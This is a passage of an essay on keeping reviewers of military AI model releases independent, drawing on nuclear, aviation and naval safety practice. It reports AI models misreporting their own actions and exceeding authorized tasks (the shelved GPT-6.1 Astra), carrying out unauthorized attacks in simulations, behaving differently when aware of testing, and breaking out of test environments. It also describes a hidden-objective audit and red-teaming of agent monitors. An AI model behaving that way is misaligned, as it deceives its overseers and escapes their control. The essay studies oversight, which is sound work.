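The Pentagon has cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of weapons in realistic conditions before troops receive them. The office wrote the 2024 manual, and its director must approve exceptions to it for programs on the oversight list. In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 27 May 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts, saying the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of new systems. The order reduced the staff from 94 to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according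 to Military Times (2025).

That left 46 people to oversee 173 weapon programs, or nearly four programs each instead of just under two, although some of the staff are administrators. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, the remaining officers received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They told the auditors that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the military services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. A halt to work on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

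People who have lost half their colleagues have a reason to stress the damage, but the auditors also concluded that the cuts limited how widely and deeply the testing office could oversee testing. They agreed that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. The audit findings concern weapons in general, and AI is probably a harder case because fewer testers know it well. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) stressed a further safeguard, the legal duty to give Congress an unclassified version of any test report that the testing office classifies or restricts. These versions let people outside the Pentagon judge whether its testers looked hard enough.

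### A release that OpenAI stopped

Some reviews do end in a refusal. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in the model's predecessor. In some tests Astra didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

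The model was worse in some ways, but it had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its limits. A customer who tried the new model for an afternoon might well have preferred it. The reviewers had tested the actual model and could compare it with the previous one, so they didn't have to rely on a first impression.

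OpenAI had also given its reviewers some power to stop things. It describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" for GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, before the company's own staff could use it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expanded safety testing of that model and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

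The refusal is still limited evidence that the company's review works. The reviewers and developers worked for the same company. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny because its agents had broken out of their test environments, so refusing may have been easier than it would have been a year earlier. The news accounts all draw on the same *Wall Street Journal* report, so they don't confirm one another. A single refusal also doesn't show how many faulty models the same process would let through.

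The case also shows how much a military buyer depends on the company. The Pentagon's 30-day goal runs from a model's public release, so by shelving this model OpenAI also kept it out of the military's queue. When a company does release a model, a military reviewer with a month to assess it will be tempted to accept the company's test results without rechecking them, which would make the second check depend heavily on the first.

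### Tests without a right answer

A warhead label is definite, but a model evaluation usually produces a rate, and someone has to decide how high a rate is acceptable. Jain described the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra as a trade-off. Two careful reviewers could read the same results and disagree, which makes it harder to tell a rubber stamp from a considered approval. Raaberg could show that a proper look would have stopped the move at Minot, but an inquiry into a model release might find that a diligent reviewer would have signed too.

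Rare faults are hard to find even with good tests. A model that makes a serious mistake once in a thousand runs has about a 90 percent chance of not making it in 100 test runs. Testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The number of situations a model may face makes such faults even harder to find. In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Department of Defense concedes that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, adds that a model's technical scores may not correspond directly to its performance in operations.

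A model may also behave differently because it is in a test, whereas a missile's payload stays the same when someone inspects it with a flashlight. The UK institute noted that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced its behavior.

These limits matter less for checks that have a right answer, such as whether the tested file matches the installed one and, usually, whether the signer opened the full report. Whether the test questions leaked is also a question of fact, though harder to establish. The lessons of Minot apply best to these clerical parts of a release, which are also the easiest to neglect when people are arguing about the scores.

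### The argument for speed

In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend. He made the ability to deliver new models within 30 days a primary criterion for buying them, and listed testing and certification among the areas where the department had to remove "blockers". He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. The 2024 manual isn't a law, so the board could presumably waive much of it. But on programs that the operational test director's office oversees, the manual lets only the director grant exceptions, and neither document settles whose decision would prevail.

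There is a reasonable case for releasing models quickly. While testers examine a new model, troops keep using an older one or go without. If the new model is better at telling a school bus from a missile launcher, the delay could lead to deaths. Software is also easier to withdraw than a weapon, and the manual already calls for testers to support a way of returning to earlier versions. Operators can find problems that laboratory testers would not think to look for, and Hegseth wanted their feedback "within days not years". CNAS makes the narrower point that a failed test of an uncrewed machine puts fewer lives at risk than a failed test of a crewed one, so test safety rules could allow for the difference.

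The argument depends on the newest model being the best one to have, but GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing tasks and worse at staying within its instructions. In the UK institute's simulations, three successive OpenAI models carried out the unauthorized attack in 0, 6.3 and 29.2 percent of runs, although the first figure comes from a smaller set of tests. On that measure, a military that always switched to the latest version would have done worse each time.

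Operators can report only the failures they notice. They will notice if a chatbot stops responding, but they may never learn that a model mislabeled a vehicle, particularly if someone then destroyed the vehicle. Being able to return to an earlier version doesn't help until someone knows there is a problem.

The strategy also rewards speed more directly than it rewards finding faults. It requires measurement of how fast teams deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and bases future funding mainly on usage and effect. Teams will want those numbers to look good, as Malmstrom's commanders wanted high test scores. The strategy doesn't require a comparable count of the faults reviewers catch before a release. He and colleagues recommended that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes can go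 ahead without a human reviewer.

How much review a model needs probably depends on its use. Thirty days may be ample for an assistant that drafts travel orders, because the person who asked for the draft will read it. The same period is much harder to defend for a model that helps choose targets, but the strategy sets the same goal for both. The June memorandum calls for commercial models "without delay" and for "rigorous" testing, without stating which takes priority when they conflict. Congress hasn't set a priority either. The House Armed Services Committee has published draft provisions for the fiscal 2027 defense act that include both a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

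## What keeps a second reviewer independent

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy tells teams to measure how fast they deploy models, but not how many faults their reviewers catch. That count would be hard to interpret anyway. If Minot's handlers had gone a year without stopping a wrong pylon, their commander couldn't have known whether the schedulers had made no mistakes or the handlers had stopped checking.

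### Seeded faults

Seeded faults get around this problem. Someone outside the review places known defects in the work, keeps a private list of them, and counts how many the reviewers find.

Many airports do this with threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The security officer judges the image as usual and then gets feedback. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe it as a way for airports to measure how well their officers detect threats. The United Kingdom regulates its use for cabin baggage, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a product page from QinetiQ, which has supported the British program for over 20 years.

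The method should also make officers better at the job. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives two reasons. Officers are more likely to miss threats that rarely appear, and the fakes make threats appear more often. The fakes also give officers feedback, which they otherwise almost never get.

It is much harder to show that officers who practice on fake bombs find more real ones, because real bombs hardly ever come through. The closest evidence comes from laboratory experiments by Wolfe's group, in which a burst of frequent targets helped searchers. The frequency of fakes probably matters too, since one in every fifty bags would still leave threats rare and one in every two would stall the queue.

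Officers can also learn to recognize the fakes. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that some of the images look artificial, which could undermine the method. An officer who notices odd edges around a pasted gun scores a hit without getting any better at recognizing guns. If the airport ranks officers by hit rate, they have a reason to study the fakes, much as Malmstrom's missileers studied the answers instead of the manuals.

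Ranking individuals is also a bad idea because a small number of seeded faults gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the rate is 70 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 46 to 88 percent. A colleague who caught 17 could easily have done better by chance. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 faults, and to within 5 points about 320. An office that seeds two faults a month would need more than three years to reach 80. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling the data and drawing on a large library of images that represent what officers are supposed to find. Pooling across a whole office would also give reviewers less reason to cheat, because the result would measure the check instead of grading one person.

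In a model release, the easiest faults to seed are clerical. The person running the exercise could submit a file whose hash differs from that of the file the testers evaluated, or a model card with a score 10 points above the one in the raw results. It is harder to plant the fault in the model itself. In 2025 Anthropic, an AI company, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Four teams is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that a reviewer's access matters as much as effort.

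Seeding can also measure how much one reviewer relies on another, which neither Minot inquiry could do. The second reviewer gets some faulty items with a colleague's approval attached and others without it. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of the faults without an approval and 45 percent of those with one, the approval made the reviewer miss about half the faults they would otherwise have caught.

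All this takes reviewers' time, and a planted fault that nobody removes becomes a real one. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted faults and confirm that all of them have been removed before the work goes ahead. A suitable fault would be a training shape with the wrong serial number, rather than a live warhead, with a supervisor ready to stop the convoy.

### What zero rejections show

If an office doesn't seed faults, its number of rejections is weaker evidence of how well it reviews than the office or its critics may claim. If 5 percent of releases are faulty, a perfect reviewer has a 13 percent chance of rejecting none of 40 (0.95 to the power of 40) and a 0.6 percent chance of rejecting none of 100. The table gives the same calculation for a lower fault rate and a weaker reviewer.

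| Faulty releases | Reviewer catches | Chance of no rejections in 40 | Chance of no rejections in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All of them | 13% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 70% | 24% | 2.8% |
| 1% | All of them | 67% | 37% |
| 1% | 70% | 76% | 50% |

A hundred approvals in a row would strongly suggest rubber-stamping if one release in twenty were faulty, but would be unremarkable if one in a hundred were. Nobody knows the fault rate for military models, and a service might take years to make 100 releases. The number of rejections also depends on the quality of the developers' work. A reviewer under pressure to look strict can easily inflate it by rejecting a few releases over trivial formatting errors.

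### Blind repetition

In blind repetition, the second reviewer works from the raw evidence and writes down a result before seeing the first reviewer's. The two reviewers then compare results. This is the strictest form of independent check, and the Sydney hospital study of primed nurses suggests why the order matters.

A failure in forensic science illustrates the same point. After bombs on trains in Madrid killed about 190 people in March 2004, an FBI examiner matched a partial fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two colleagues and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match, all knowing what he had concluded. The Spanish police doubted the match and traced the print to an Algerian man. By then the FBI had held Mayfield for two weeks.

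Psychologists then used the case in an experiment. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched years earlier in real casework, but said it was the pair wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Three now saw no match, one couldn't decide, and one stood by the original judgment. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but the examiners had judged the same prints before, so what they were told is the most likely reason that most of them changed their minds.

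Blind repetition roughly doubles the work, so few organizations could use it for everything. The FBI introduced it for only some cases. Blind repetition also fails if both reviewers start from the same bad source. Two schedulers at Minot working separately from the same slides would have named the same wrong pylon. And if managers start to praise a high rate of agreement, reviewers will phone each other before they write anything down.

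For a model release, a second team would receive the weights and the independent test set, run the evaluation, and record a score before opening the model card. The two teams' scores won't match exactly. If a model is right 98 percent of the time and each team tests it on 1,000 fresh images, chance alone can put their scores about 1.2 points apart. The teams should agree in advance on how large a gap calls for an explanation, or they will be tempted to explain away any gap they find.

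### A separate reporting line

A reviewer who reports to someone in a hurry will eventually rush reviews too. The US Navy has done more than most organizations to prevent this, in its nuclear reactors and its submarine safety program.

The admiral who heads the office overseeing the Navy's reactors serves an eight-year term, longer than almost any commander who might ask for a favor stays in a job. About once a year, a team of examiners boards each nuclear-powered ship, watches the crew run its reactor through simulated emergencies, and reviews the logs. The examiners work for the fleet commander, not for the squadron that prepared the ship. A crew that does badly enough can lose permission to operate its reactor until it improves.

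By the Navy's account, its ships have accumulated more than 7,000 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident. The examinations can't fully explain this record, since the Navy also selects its reactor operators carefully and designs its reactors conservatively. Even so, in 2007 sailors on the submarine USS Hampton skipped the daily tests of their reactor's cooling water for weeks and wrote false results in the log. A routine review exposed them that September, and the Navy removed the captain. The reviewers had looked for more than completed entries.

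The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, began after USS Thresher sank on a test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy thought a pipe joint had probably burst. Before the dive, the shipyard had tested a sample of Thresher's brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent of them substandard. It left most of the joints untested. If the same share of all the joints was substandard, the submarine would have had about 400 bad ones.

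SUBSAFE covers only what keeps a submarine watertight and lets it surface after flooding. Within that scope, the Navy requires physical evidence for every part, such as a measurement or a test record, and doesn't accept a statement that someone is satisfied. It also divides authority among three parties. The program manager controls money and schedule but may choose only among options that the engineering authority has accepted. A separate safety office audits both.

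The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE-certified. This record is impressive, but submarines would probably have become safer anyway as designs improved, and some of the earlier losses involved primitive boats.

Its worst known lapse was a failure to detect falsified test results. Between 1985 and 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, faked strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel meant for submarine hulls. She pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. The shipyards and auditors had relied on the foundry's certificates for three decades, until a colleague in her laboratory noticed altered records. The safety office was independent of the shipbuilders, but its evidence still came from the supplier. Blind retests of a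 few samples a year at another laboratory might have caught her within months.

The same gap could open in a model release. The Pentagon's operational test office reports separately from the program manager, but unless it has the staff to run its own tests, it can't find a fault that is missing from the developer's data. Separation also slows decisions, and examiners who never build anything lose touch with the work. Crews can also start rehearsing for an outside examination, as happened with the Air Force's inspections after 2008.

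### Protected time and a staffing floor

The simplest way to protect a reviewer's time is to set a minimum review time and stop the work when the office can't meet it. The office can set a minimum number of staff in the same way. If a required pilot is ill or has reached the legal limit on hours, for example, an airline must hold the flight until a replacement arrives, and no manager can decide to fly with only the remaining pilot.

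Suppose a release office has four reviewers, each with 25 hours a week for close reading. If every release needs two people for 12 hours each, the office can handle four a week. A fifth release has to wait if the office enforces the 12 hours as a minimum. Otherwise, each reviewer spends 10 hours on each release, and nobody will notice. With eight releases, each reviewer spends about six hours on each, and the forms look the same. Something like this happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

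A minimum review time rules out checks that are too short to be real, like the one in the shelter at Minot, but there is little direct evidence that it makes reviewers catch more errors.

Minimum requirements usually fail through exceptions, as the Navy's rules on expired certificates did in Japan. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could also waive a minimum review time. Wartime commanders do need some way to go ahead with fewer people, but an exception does less damage if it expires after a few weeks, carries the name of the person who granted it, and is counted by someone outside the chain of command.

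A minimum review time can also become a maximum. If the minimum is 12 hours, a reviewer who finishes in nine may leave the file open for three more, and one who needs 20 may feel obliged to stop at 12.

### Authority to stop, and protection for using it

If Minot's maintenance chief had held stop-work authority, her objection would have halted the tow at once, and it would have stayed halted until she was satisfied or someone senior overruled her on the record. On a US aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something on the landing area can stop an aircraft from landing. This authority causes some needless delays, most of them a few minutes long.

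People use such authority only if they expect not to be punished for it, and aviation has the best-known arrangement for protecting them. On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

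The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots had reason to be wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details from each report. The FAA generally won't penalize an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days and it was neither a crime nor an accident. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have filed more than two million reports.

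A large number of reports shows that people trust the reporting system. It doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. People choose whether to file, so nobody can work out from the reports how common a mistake is. Pilots may also file partly to protect themselves from a penalty. If a commander treats the number of reports as a measure of safety, staff will soon learn whether to file more or fewer. In a section of six airmen, removing the names from a report does little to hide people's identities.

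A model reviewer needs the authority to stop as well as a confidential way to report, because a confidential report usually arrives after the event. A refusal should hold until a named senior official overrides it in writing, and a reviewer who sees others cut corners should be able to report it without going through the program office.

A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile this protection is. In October 2026 the company fired three employees for, in its words, violating policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and an outsider can't tell which side is right. The effect on the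 remaining staff may be the same either way, because all of them saw people lose their jobs after talking to reviewers.

### Rotating pairs

Rotating partners makes collusion harder and probably also weakens the courtesy that stops one friend from checking another. US law applies the idea to accountants by requiring the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years. An office of six reviewers can form 15 different pairs. If the office assigns them at random, it can also see whether pairs that include a particular reviewer catch more errors.

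Evidence from aviation points partly the other way. US accident investigators reviewed 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which crew errors played a part. They had records of how long the pilots had flown together for only about 15 of them, and about three quarters of those accidents happened on the pair's first day together. The sample is small and new pairs are common in airlines, so this is suggestive at best. Still, pilots who know each other's habits probably coordinate better and find it easier to speak up.

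Rotation seems to suit reviewers better than crews, because two people handling a warhead have to work smoothly together, while two people reviewing a test report don't. For a model release, the office could draw the reviewer's name at random after the developer submits the file, so developers can't steer their work to the most lenient reviewer. Short-staffed units tend to drop rotation first, or to swap the names on the roster while the same two friends keep working together.

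### Outside evaluators

All the measures so far leave the reviewer inside the organization. In September 2026 the leading AI companies said they would also allow outside reviewers. Two months earlier, during a test, agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committing his company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Later that month several companies signed the White House accord, which calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

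An evaluator who works inside a company can see failures that a final test misses. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo sells its services to AI companies and wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

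The two companies then had to decide how much to show the evaluators and how much the evaluators could publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from Reuters, cites people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access, and be safe from retaliation.

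Ten days later Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, laptops, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Less established evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

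OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary, and most are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged files or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
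| Company may redact | Yes, narrowly | Yes, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Yes, for non-public information |
| Evaluator may publicly describe the effect of limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is unusually frank about the terms of its pilot. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It promises to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so readers can at least see where the review stopped.

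The restrictions on talking to employees could matter more than the redactions. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo's team may speak to, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messaging system. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo can publish what it learns in a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The bomb wing at Minot would have passed a review on those terms if the pre-approved list had left out the maintenance chief. OpenAI told the broadcaster that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the program and the choice of partners but concluded that the program didn't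 meet Altman's pledge.

Money is a further problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for its other embedded evaluator, a specialist AI business within the consulting firm Accenture, and said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the researchers' letter had argued against evaluators with such commercial ties. Evaluators who don't take the companies' money can still be close to them. Gyges, who thinks METR cannot check Anthropic at all, notes that METR admits some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building some of those employees also use. He adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority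 whenever it likes. That is the main difference from a bank supervisor, whom the bank can't dismiss.

Outside reviewers can find problems that a company has missed. METR's list of publications shows that in 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, and that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found vulnerabilities the companies hadn't known about. The tests resembled seeded faults, since the testers tried to slip bad behavior past the monitors. But outside reviewers have limited capacity. METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was meant to take two days at OpenAI but took six, and the fuller set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment"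 than people, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The companies that signed the AI accord are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Hiring an auditor by the deadline is easy to verify, but a company could do so with an auditor that sees very little.

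A military could avoid some of these weaknesses by writing access into the purchase contract and using evaluators with security clearances, who could read a model's training records without the company worrying that they would take its secrets to a rival. But the armed services want the model too, so an evaluator who answers only to the office buying it isn't independent.

### Fewer checks and one owner

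The usual reaction to a failure is to add a signature, but the earlier arithmetic suggests that this often achieves little. Suppose the first of five checkers misses 10 percent of faults, and each of the others looks properly only one time in ten and still misses 10 percent when they do. Together they miss 6.9 percent of faults, while two independent checkers who both look properly miss 1 percent. The people who would have signed third, fourth and fifth could instead free up enough time for the second checker, or build and hide the seeded faults.

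SUBSAFE is a fairly good example of restraint because it requires a lot of evidence about a limited set of parts. The bomber force's approach was closer to the opposite, with at least five chances to identify the payload at Minot but nobody responsible for whether the checks together would find a warhead.

One accountable owner could fill that gap. The owner would know the catch rate, set the minimum time and staffing, count the exceptions, and abolish checks that catch nothing, but would not approve releases or movements. The owner would need to sit outside the program office, and someone else would have to plant the faults, since otherwise the owner would be grading their own work. An owner judged by the catch rate could raise it by asking for easier faults.

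There are two good objections to removing checks. A second person still deters theft and sabotage, so a low catch rate is no reason to let one person work alone with a weapon. And the check that worked in August 2007 was the last one, by the crew unloading the bomber at Barksdale. Anyone cutting checks that summer might well have cut that one because so many people had already looked. So an owner should measure the checks before removing any, and keep the ones that catch seeded faults other people have missed.

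A model release could need only three checks. One reviewer would confirm that the tested file is the one the unit will install. Another team would rerun the main evaluation blind. A named official would have a fixed number of hours to read the full report and the power to refuse the release. This process would require fewer signatures than many offices collect now, but it would probably take longer.
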